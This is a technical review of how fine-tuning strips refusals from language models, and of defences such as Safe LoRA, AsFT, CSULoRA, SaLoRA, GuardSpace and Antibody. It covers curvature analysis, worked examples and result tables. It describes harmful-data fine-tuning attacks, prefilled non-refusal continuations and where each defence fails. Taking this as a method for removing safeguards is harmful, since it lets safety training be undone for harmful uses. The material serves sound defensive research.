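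A concentrated spectrum isn't necessarily steep, because concentration depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 are as concentrated as eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, but the same size move along the leading direction does 100 times as much damage in the first case. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, extra safety training made the leading safety directions far flatter, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still removed most refusals. Since the starting point was so flat, either the weights must have moved a long way or the curvature must have risen as they moved. A Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning can't measure the distance moved or the change in curvature.

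### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues then tested whether the Fisher matrix could identify dangerous fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they took the total change ΔW, compressed it with the same random projection into a vector w, and computed

overlap score = wᵀFw

Apart from a factor of one half, this is the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. They compared it with the harmfulness scores from the seven datasets described earlier.

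With full fine-tuning, explicitly harmful data and bad advice produced higher overlap scores than ordinary benign data. The 100 selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the bad advice, but their overlap score was not clearly different from those of benign datasets. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

A high score can also come from a large weight change rather than a dangerous direction, because doubling ΔW quadruples the score. Dividing the score by the squared length of ΔW would remove this effect, and a random weight change of the same length would provide a baseline. A developer can compute the score only after fine-tuning the model, but does not need any harmful test requests.

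Springer and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure with LoRA. One is that LoRA's intruder dimensions make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. The other is that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling, which the score leaves out. The second explanation is doubtful, because the final weight change already includes any movement that curvature caused. In the worked example, the quadratic estimate at s = −0.2 is 2, regardless of how training reached that value of s. Better explanations could be a change too large for the quadratic estimate, interactions between modules, or noise from the random projection.

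For the same reason, even a perfect match between the overlap score and harmfulness would not show that curvature had steered training into the sensitive directions. Training that overlapped with those directions from the start could reach the same final weights. The score also doesn't test whether the safety loss grows as the fourth power of t. Testing that would require measuring the loss at several points early in training, where it should rise about 16-fold each time t doubles if the law holds.

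Testing the coupling directly seems feasible, because the vector Hg needs only two extra gradients with the approximation that Granziol and Juarev applied to a model with 120 billion weights. Springer and colleagues say that the necessary second-order analysis takes too much computation, which is true of the full Hessian, but this test doesn't need the full Hessian. One could take responses that the model generates to risky prompts, compute the gradient of each response's log-probability, and average the squared dot products of these gradients with Hg. The result is (Hg)ᵀF(Hg), which is the square of the coupling plus a small contribution from outside the sensitive subspace.

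### Drift during fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured how weights drift during benign fine-tuning. They trained models on 3,000 harmful examples and called the resulting weight changes danger directions. They then used LoRA to train the original models on harmless instructions and tracked how far the weights moved along these directions.

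When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from the instruction dataset Dolly, the distance rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The distance then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. The distance also rose throughout training in two Llama models and on Alpaca data, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety at a steadier rate on Alpaca.

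These measurements fit a safety basin, in which early drift does little harm and later drift crosses the basin's edge. They fit the second-order regime less well. In that regime, the path starts perpendicular to the danger direction and curvature bends it toward that direction, so drift should start slowly and accelerate. The measured drift was fast from the start, which suggests that the path initially pointed partly along the danger direction.

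However, the danger directions come from harmful fine-tuning and aren't eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, so drift along those eigenvectors could differ. The directions may also include changes that most fine-tuning makes, such as adapting to a new style of answer. Ponkshe and colleagues found this kind of overlap between updates from training on mathematics and updates from training on harmful data. Wang and colleagues saw almost no drift along a safety direction, but they had produced that direction with a different training method. A direction from a second harmless dataset would be a better control.

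Selecting training examples by their gradients is another way to test the effect of initial overlap. *When Safety Routing Breaks* ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, then fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 that matched least. The original chat model's attack success rate was 52.7% after this training, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. For the version trained on 256 extra safety examples, the rates were 54.2% and 83.0%. With a second ranking method, the reduction was smaller for these two models, and for a third model the rate rose from 63.4% to 70.6%. First-order overlap therefore seems to explain some of the damage, but much remains even when the initial gradients conflict little. The rest could come from curvature coupling, Adam's rescaling of the gradient, or overlap that the rankings missed.

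*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that fine-tuning leaves the safety region of the loss landscape largely undisturbed. As evidence, it reports that losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations above 0.77, whereas correlations on task and general data were low or negative. But changing every example's loss by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation. If fine-tuning lowered the total loss on every harmful answer by 3, the correlation would be 1, yet each harmful answer would be about 20 times as likely. The result suggests that the model still ranks harmful examples similarly, which can be true even if it refuses far less often.

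### Flat for one loss, steep for another

The projection experiments of Song and colleagues showed that networks learn mostly by moving in directions where the training loss has low curvature. This is compatible with the idea that fine-tuning damages safety by moving in steep directions, because the two claims concern different losses. In the worked example, the fine-tuning loss has no curvature along s, while the safety loss has a curvature of 100.

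This can happen even in a single layer. Suppose harmful requests produce an input of size 10 along some direction a, and mathematics problems produce an input of 0.1. With a squared-error loss, the curvature for a weight that acts on a is the square of the input, so it is 100 for the harmful requests and 0.01 for the mathematics problems. The slope is the input times the error, so for an error of 1, the mathematics problems give a slope of 0.1, which is small but far from negligible.

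Training on mathematics would then move this weight by about 0.1 by t = 1, adding ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 to the safety loss. Weak inputs reduce curvature much more than slope, so training can move the weights along a direction in which the training loss has almost no curvature. If the mathematics problems produced no input along a, the slope and curvature would both be zero, and the weight would not move.

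Flatness in the fine-tuning loss can also make the damage worse, because nothing limits how far the weights move. Adding the safety loss ½ · 100 · s² to the fine-tuning loss in the first worked example pushes s back towards zero. At t = 1, s is then about −0.001 instead of −0.05, and the safety loss is about 0.00005 instead of 0.125. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the models stayed inside the safety basin, whereas training on the harmful examples alone took them out of it.

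The steep directions of the fine-tuning loss also limit how long the fourth-power law can hold. Suppose the safety loss is unchanged, but the fine-tuning loss, in coordinates (u, s), has a steep direction (0.8, 0.6) with curvature 10 and a flat direction (0.6, −0.8) with a constant slope. Training starts with velocity (1, 0), which is 0.8 times the steep direction plus 0.6 times the flat one. Their contributions to the velocity along s are 0.48 and −0.48, which initially cancel.

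The weights soon reach the valley floor, and movement along the steep direction fades. Movement along the flat direction continues and lowers s at a steady rate of 0.48. Between t = 0.01 and t = 0.02, the safety loss rises 15-fold, close to the 16-fold increase that the fourth-power law predicts. Between t = 1 and t = 2, it rises only 4.5-fold, close to the fourfold increase expected from steady drift.

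The change from one pattern to the other happens at about t = 1/λ, where λ is here the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in its steep direction. Each training step advances t by the learning rate η, so at the stability limit, where λ = 2/η, the change would come within the first step. In a shallower direction with a curvature of 0.01/η, it would take about 100 steps, whereas Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned their models on 100 examples in about 25 steps.

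## Defences built on this geometry

Fine-tuning can move a model's weights in directions that hardly affect the new task but sharply affect refusals. Researchers have designed several defences around this idea. Projection methods remove or shrink part of the weight change. Flatness methods prepare the model before fine-tuning so that harmful examples influence it less. Restoration methods repair the model afterwards.

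### One projection step

The simplest projection acts on a gradient. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the safety gradient. If g·s is negative, a step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. Subtracting the part of g that lies along s removes the conflict:

g_new = g − (g·s / ‖s‖²)s

If the task gradient is g = (3, −4) and the safety gradient is s = (1, 2), then g·s = −5 and ‖s‖² = 5, so removing the component of g along s gives g_new = (4, −2). An ordinary step −ηg would raise the safety loss by about 5η. The projected step −ηg_new leaves it unchanged to first order, because g_new is perpendicular to s. The projected step still lowers the task loss by about 20η, compared with 25η for the ordinary step.

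This calculation leaves out curvature. Suppose that the safety loss also has a curvature of 100 along the first weight, and that η is 0.1. The ordinary step, (−0.3, 0.4), raises the safety loss by 0.5 through the slope and 4.5 through the curvature. The projected step, (−0.4, 0.2), avoids the 0.5 but adds 8 through the curvature, so it does more damage. If the model starts at a minimum of the safety loss, s is zero and the projection leaves the step unchanged. A defence against damage from curvature has to choose the directions to protect in some other way.

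### Directions from the alignment update

Defences can take their directions from the alignment update, D = W_aligned − W_base. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, Safe LoRA (2024). After ordinary LoRA training, Safe LoRA projects the change in selected layers onto a subspace computed from D and discards the rest.

AsFT, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead adds a penalty during training:

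L = L_task + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖², with P = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

The matrix P keeps the part of the change that lies along the alignment update, and the penalty discourages the rest. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the data. On average, a moderation model flagged 21.5% of the answers to harmful requests as unsafe after ordinary training, 6.8% after Safe LoRA and 4.1% after AsFT. AsFT preserved task accuracy, while Safe LoRA lowered it by about two points.

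It is less clear that the direction of the penalty explains this result. If D is a square matrix of full rank, P is the identity and the penalty is always zero, so the experiments must have used a different version of the formula. If D is the whole alignment update treated as a single direction, P projects onto one line in weight space. Harmful updates had an average cosine of 0.0006 with that line, so the penalty would cover more than 99.9999% of their squared length. AsFT would then be almost the same as penalizing any movement away from the original model.

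Yang and colleagues tried penalising only the part along the alignment update, and this gave no protection. But on the single-line reading, that penalty would have restricted almost nothing. A plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖² would be a better control.

AsFT also needs the base model, which developers don't always release. A version that works without it estimates a harmful direction from harmful data and steers training away from that direction. In tests with 10% harmful data, this version reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%.

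CSULoRA corrects a finished LoRA update without further training. It finds the main output and input directions of D, then splits ΔW into four blocks according to whether each part lies inside or outside those directions on each side. The block inside both sets stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks by the factor

1/(1 + E_b/E_ref)

where E_b is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the untouched block plus 5% of the total. The strongest possible shrinkage is therefore to 1/21 of the original size. A final step converts the result back to the original LoRA rank.

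Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The table gives attack success rates and instruction-following scores, both in per cent. It also includes SaLoRA (2025), explained below.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, task score | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, task score |
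|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models but lowered Llama's task score by about four points. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama. The researchers also tried lowering the threshold that determines which layers Safe LoRA changes, but the method then changed very few layers and gave nearly the same results as ordinary LoRA.

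The attack success rates rely on a list of refusal phrases, so they don't measure how harmful the answers were. The comparison also lacks a control that shrinks the whole LoRA update by one factor. Less fine-tuning usually means less damage, so without that control it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right directions.

### Directions from harmful prompts

Other projections are computed from the model's activations on harmful requests. SaLoRA adds a fixed module that removes the part of the LoRA layer's output that lies along the features the original model produced for those requests.

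GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, introduced, works on the input side instead. It runs several hundred harmful prompts through the model and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. It then computes C = XXᵀ and finds the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero. These are the input directions that the prompts never use. With P as the projection onto them, the layer computes

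(W′ + BAP)x

where B and A are the trainable LoRA matrices and W′ is the original matrix, adjusted so that the model starts unchanged. For any recorded input x, Px is zero, so training B and A can't change the layer's output.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how these methods differ. Suppose harmful requests activate only the first input and mathematics problems only the second. The outputs are a refusal score and a mathematics score. Safety training made the refusal score respond to the first input, so D has a single non-zero entry. Fine-tuning produces a ΔW with rows (−1, 1) and (1, 3). The table gives the change in the refusal and mathematics scores, in that order, for each kind of request.

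| Method | Rows of ΔW that remain | Harmful request | Mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1), (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Projection onto the alignment outputs (Safe LoRA) | (−1, 1), (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shrinkage outside the alignment block (CSULoRA) | (−1, 0.62), (0.62, 0.45) | (−1, 0.62) | (0.62, 0.45) |
| Removal of the safety outputs (SaLoRA) | (0, 0), (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
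| Removal of the harmful inputs (GuardSpace) | (0, 1), (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |

The example is a worst case for methods based on the alignment update, because its fine-tuning partly reverses alignment. A reversal lies along the same line as the alignment update, so these methods keep it. The tiny cosines that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that harmful training usually goes in a different direction, in which case the methods would remove most of it.

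In the SaLoRA row, the refusal score is safe, but a harmful request still changes the other output, and later layers could turn that change into a harmful answer. This might explain SaLoRA's uneven results. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that three models fine-tuned with SaLoRA on Dolly, a benign instruction dataset, had unsafe response rates of 0% to 8.1%, compared with 21.4% to 25.5% for ordinary LoRA. But in the CSULoRA experiments, where 5% of the training examples were unsafe, SaLoRA helped only a little on Llama and not at all on Gemma.

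GuardSpace blocks both changes for the recorded prompts, and it held up better when the data contained harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics, and varied the share that were harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers to other harmful requests that a moderation model flagged as unsafe, and the average mathematics accuracy.

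| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 24.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 | 22.8 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | 23.8 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 24.3 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 25.9 |

The drop for LoRA at 15% suggests that single runs vary a lot, so any one gap in the table is uncertain. But GuardSpace stayed below 4% at every share of harmful data, while the other methods' rates mostly rose with that share. With 10% harmful data, GuardSpace's rate averaged 2.7% over four tasks, compared with 7.8% for the combination of recovery examples and first-token limits that Qi and colleagues proposed.

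GuardSpace also starts B and A from the parts of W that matter least for harmful prompts, but most of its protection comes from the projection. With 10% harmful data, the share of unsafe answers was 3.6% with the full method, 5.2% without the special starting values, and 52.0% without the projection. A random projection gave no protection, so restricting the update isn't enough by itself.

The small advantage in accuracy is harder to interpret because GuardSpace trained matrices of rank 128, whereas the LoRA baseline used rank 8 on two attention matrices.

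The preparation takes 17 to 24 minutes for models with 7 to 9 billion weights and needs 44 to 58 gigabytes of graphics memory. Training then needs no more resources than ordinary LoRA. Using too few prompts weakens the protection. With 120 instead of 520, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, though 220 prompts were nearly enough. Protection also varied between models. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the share of unsafe answers was 12.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.4% for Mistral-7B, much lower than with LoRA but slightly above the original models' 9.6% and 10.4%.

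### Entanglement and drift

The main objection to projection comes from Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that removing parts of a weight update reduced harmfulness and mathematics accuracy together. If safety and useful learning share directions, a projection must either allow some damage to safety or block some learning. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace CSULoRA takes from the alignment update may include directions unrelated to safety.

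GuardSpace's results don't necessarily contradict this objection. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for separate output directions in the weight changes, whereas GuardSpace relies on harmful prompts and task examples producing different inputs inside the model. Two tasks can share output directions and still have different inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace on film-review sentiment, news topics, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, none of which looks much like a harmful request. Questions about medicine or computer security probably share more inputs with harmful prompts, and GuardSpace would then block more of the learning. In the two-input layer, a legitimate question with inputs (1, 0.2) should raise the mathematics score by 1.6, but the projection reduces the increase to 0.6.

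The guarantee is also narrower in practice than the formula suggests. If each of the 520 prompts has 20 tokens, X has 10,400 columns in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions. These columns would probably span the whole space, leaving no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the method would have to treat very small eigenvalues as zero. The guarantee covers only the recorded prompts, and unseen requests are protected only to the extent that they use the same input directions.

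There is some evidence that the protection extends to new prompts. When Zhang and colleagues built the projection from prompts about gender, race and religion, the model gave unsafe answers to prompts about disability no more often than the original model did. Results on HEx-PHI were mixed. GuardSpace had an attack success rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.6% for AsFT, but the moderation model flagged 18.8% of GuardSpace's answers and 12.7% of AsFT's.

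A fixed projection has another weakness, which is that the sensitive directions can change as the weights move. The curved valley from the discussion of Springer and colleagues' theory shows the effect. There the safety loss is

50(s + 0.05u²)²

and fine-tuning increases u. At the start, safety is steep only along s, so a fixed projection holds s at zero. By the time u reaches 2, the safety loss is 50 × 0.2² = 2. Without the projection, training would have followed the valley floor and done almost no damage. Recomputing the sensitive directions during training would help, but each update needs new gradients on safety examples.

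This kind of drift affects GuardSpace less, at least for the recorded prompts. If the first layer's output for a prompt can't change, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. An unseen prompt lacks this protection, so a small change in one layer's output can shift the next layer's input, possibly into directions that training is free to use.

### Flattening the loss on harmful answers

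"Flatness" can refer to several losses. Watts and colleagues flattened the pre-training loss, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* used sharpness-aware fine-tuning to flatten the loss on the new task. A developer could also flatten the safety loss around the safety-trained weights, so that the same change in the weights does less damage to safety.

Antibody, a method by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, flattens the loss on harmful answers. During safety training, it adds a penalty on

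L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ)

where L_harm is the loss on harmful answers and the minimum is over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ. The penalty measures how much a short move could lower the harmful loss. For small ρ this is about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, so the method mainly reduces slope rather than curvature.

A simple model shows what each kind of flattening can do. Suppose the safety loss is ½λs² and fine-tuning moves s at a constant speed h. After time t, the damage is ½λh²t². Flattening the safety loss lowers λ, while Antibody lowers the part of h that comes from harmful examples. Antibody doesn't lower the part from benign examples, because they have a different loss.

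The harmful gradient is difficult to make small because safety training makes harmful answers unlikely, and unlikely tokens have large gradients with respect to the model's output scores. The gradient with respect to the weights can be small only if those scores barely change with the weights, or if their contributions to it cancel. Other training may undo either condition.

Antibody therefore adds a second layer of protection during fine-tuning. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the given answer y with that of a standard refusal:

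r = log [p(y|x) / p(refusal|x)]

The defence then weights each example in proportion to exp(r). If a benign example has r = 2 and a harmful one has r = −3, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007. A further term in the safety training teaches the model to keep refusing after a small step towards harmful answers, so that these weights stay reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues tested each part on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics and 20% harmful. The table shows the results with the parts added one at a time.

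| Training | Unsafe answers, % | Mathematics accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Plus flattening | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Plus example weights | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Plus refusal term (full method) | 1.2 | 15.1 |

Flattening removed a little under half of the unsafe answers, so most of the remaining protection came from recognising harmful examples during fine-tuning. The full method worked about equally well when anywhere from 5% to 25% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With no harmful data, it reduced unsafe answers from 2.1% to 1.0%. This is only weak evidence about benign fine-tuning, because there was hardly any damage to prevent.

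Protection was weaker under heavier training. After 100 passes through a small set of general instructions with 20% harmful data, the share of unsafe answers was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training. The share of unsafe answers also rose clearly at the highest learning rates tested. The usual objection to flatness is that a small slope slows movement but doesn't stop it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that sharpness-aware fine-tuning also protected refusals less on larger datasets in most of the models it tested.

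Antibody also takes the most computing time of these methods. Safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0 on one graphics processor, and each fine-tuning run took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. A provider needs to do the safety training only once per model. Antibody also needs a collection of harmful requests with harmful answers. Reducing this collection from about 5,000 examples to 1,000 raised the average share of unsafe answers over three tasks from 1.3% to 6.4%.

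### Restoration after fine-tuning

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a repair for models that have already lost refusals. It raises the loss on harmful answers while trying to leave the fine-tuned task alone, using the update

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the task data. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step long where the task loss is flat and short where it is steep.

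Suppose the task loss has curvature 20 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the harmful gradient is (1, 1). A plain step of (1, 1) raises the harmful loss by about 2 and the task loss by about 10. The curvature-aware step, scaled to give the same rise in harmful loss, is about (0.01, 1.99) and raises the task loss by only 0.2.

In practice, the method can't compute H, so it estimates the effect of H⁻¹, for the LoRA weights only, from ten pairs of small steps and the resulting changes in the gradient. Ten pairs give the curvature in at most ten directions, and the method relies on a default assumption for the rest. It runs three rounds, each taking about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

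The researchers fine-tuned three models on Dolly and tested them on 382 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 25.5 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| LoRA with restoration | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The repair undid some of the new learning, raising the loss on Dolly by 0.1 to 0.2. This apparently exceeded the intended limit of 0.1 in two of the models. Accuracy on school mathematics improved in all three.

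The researchers justify the method by arguing that the loss landscape for harmful content persists after fine-tuning. Besides the correlations described earlier, they compared maps of the loss before and after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.5% on harmful content and 20.4% on general instructions. After LoRA training, it differed by 12.8% on harmful content and 72.0% on general instructions. But each map covers only two directions in weight space and uses 32 examples.

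The method doesn't require the original model's landscape to survive fine-tuning. It computes its gradient and curvature only at the fine-tuned model, and it needs only directions that strongly affect harmful answers and have little effect on the task. Its success is therefore little evidence that the landscape survived.

Part of the recovery may also occur because each round shrinks the LoRA weights slightly, which moves the model back towards the original. In Qwen, the correlation between the restored and original models' losses on Dolly rose from 0.01 to 0.46, which is consistent with a partial return. As with CSULoRA, a control that only shrinks the update would help test this explanation. Training on one well-chosen refusal would be another useful comparison, since Zhang and colleagues found in *Safety at One Shot* that this could restore refusals even after harmful fine-tuning.

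The restored safety was still shallow. When the answer already began with four non-refusal tokens, Llama-3.1-8B continued harmfully in 63.0% of cases, compared with 78.4% without restoration and 47.4% for the original model. Raising the loss on harmful answers makes the model less likely to start one, but the model seems to have regained little ability to recover partway through.

### Accidental and deliberate damage

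A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data can use any of these methods to preserve the model's refusals. The evidence for this use is fairly good. Restoration and SaLoRA removed most of the damage from fine-tuning on Dolly, and AsFT and GuardSpace reduced the smaller damage from clean mathematics data. These experiments didn't systematically measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

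Harmful examples in data that customers upload to a fine-tuning service are a harder problem. The provider still controls the training, so it can apply a projection, weight the examples or correct the result. In most tests on such data, GuardSpace kept unsafe answers to a few per cent with harmful shares of up to 20%, and Antibody did the same with shares of up to 25%. Their scores can't be compared directly, because the undefended models differed too much. With 20% harmful data mixed into school mathematics, ordinary training led to 60.0% unsafe answers in the GuardSpace experiments and 23.9% in the Antibody experiments.

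The evidence for these defences is weakest when someone has the weights and wants to remove the refusals. GuardSpace's projection, AsFT's penalty and Antibody's example weights protect a model only if the person training it uses them. CSULoRA and restoration work only if someone applies the correction afterwards. Only Antibody's safety training leaves its protection in the weights, and in the test above, flattening alone still left 13.0% of answers unsafe.

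The experiments also use fixed datasets and a limited range of settings, so they provide little evidence about a person who keeps training until the model stops refusing. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested defences under common conditions and found that those acting at a single stage of fine-tuning rarely protected against attacks at another. *TamperBench* found at least one effective way to make each of 21 open models harmful. A more informative test would measure how much harmful training a model withstands before it stops refusing, with and without the defence.
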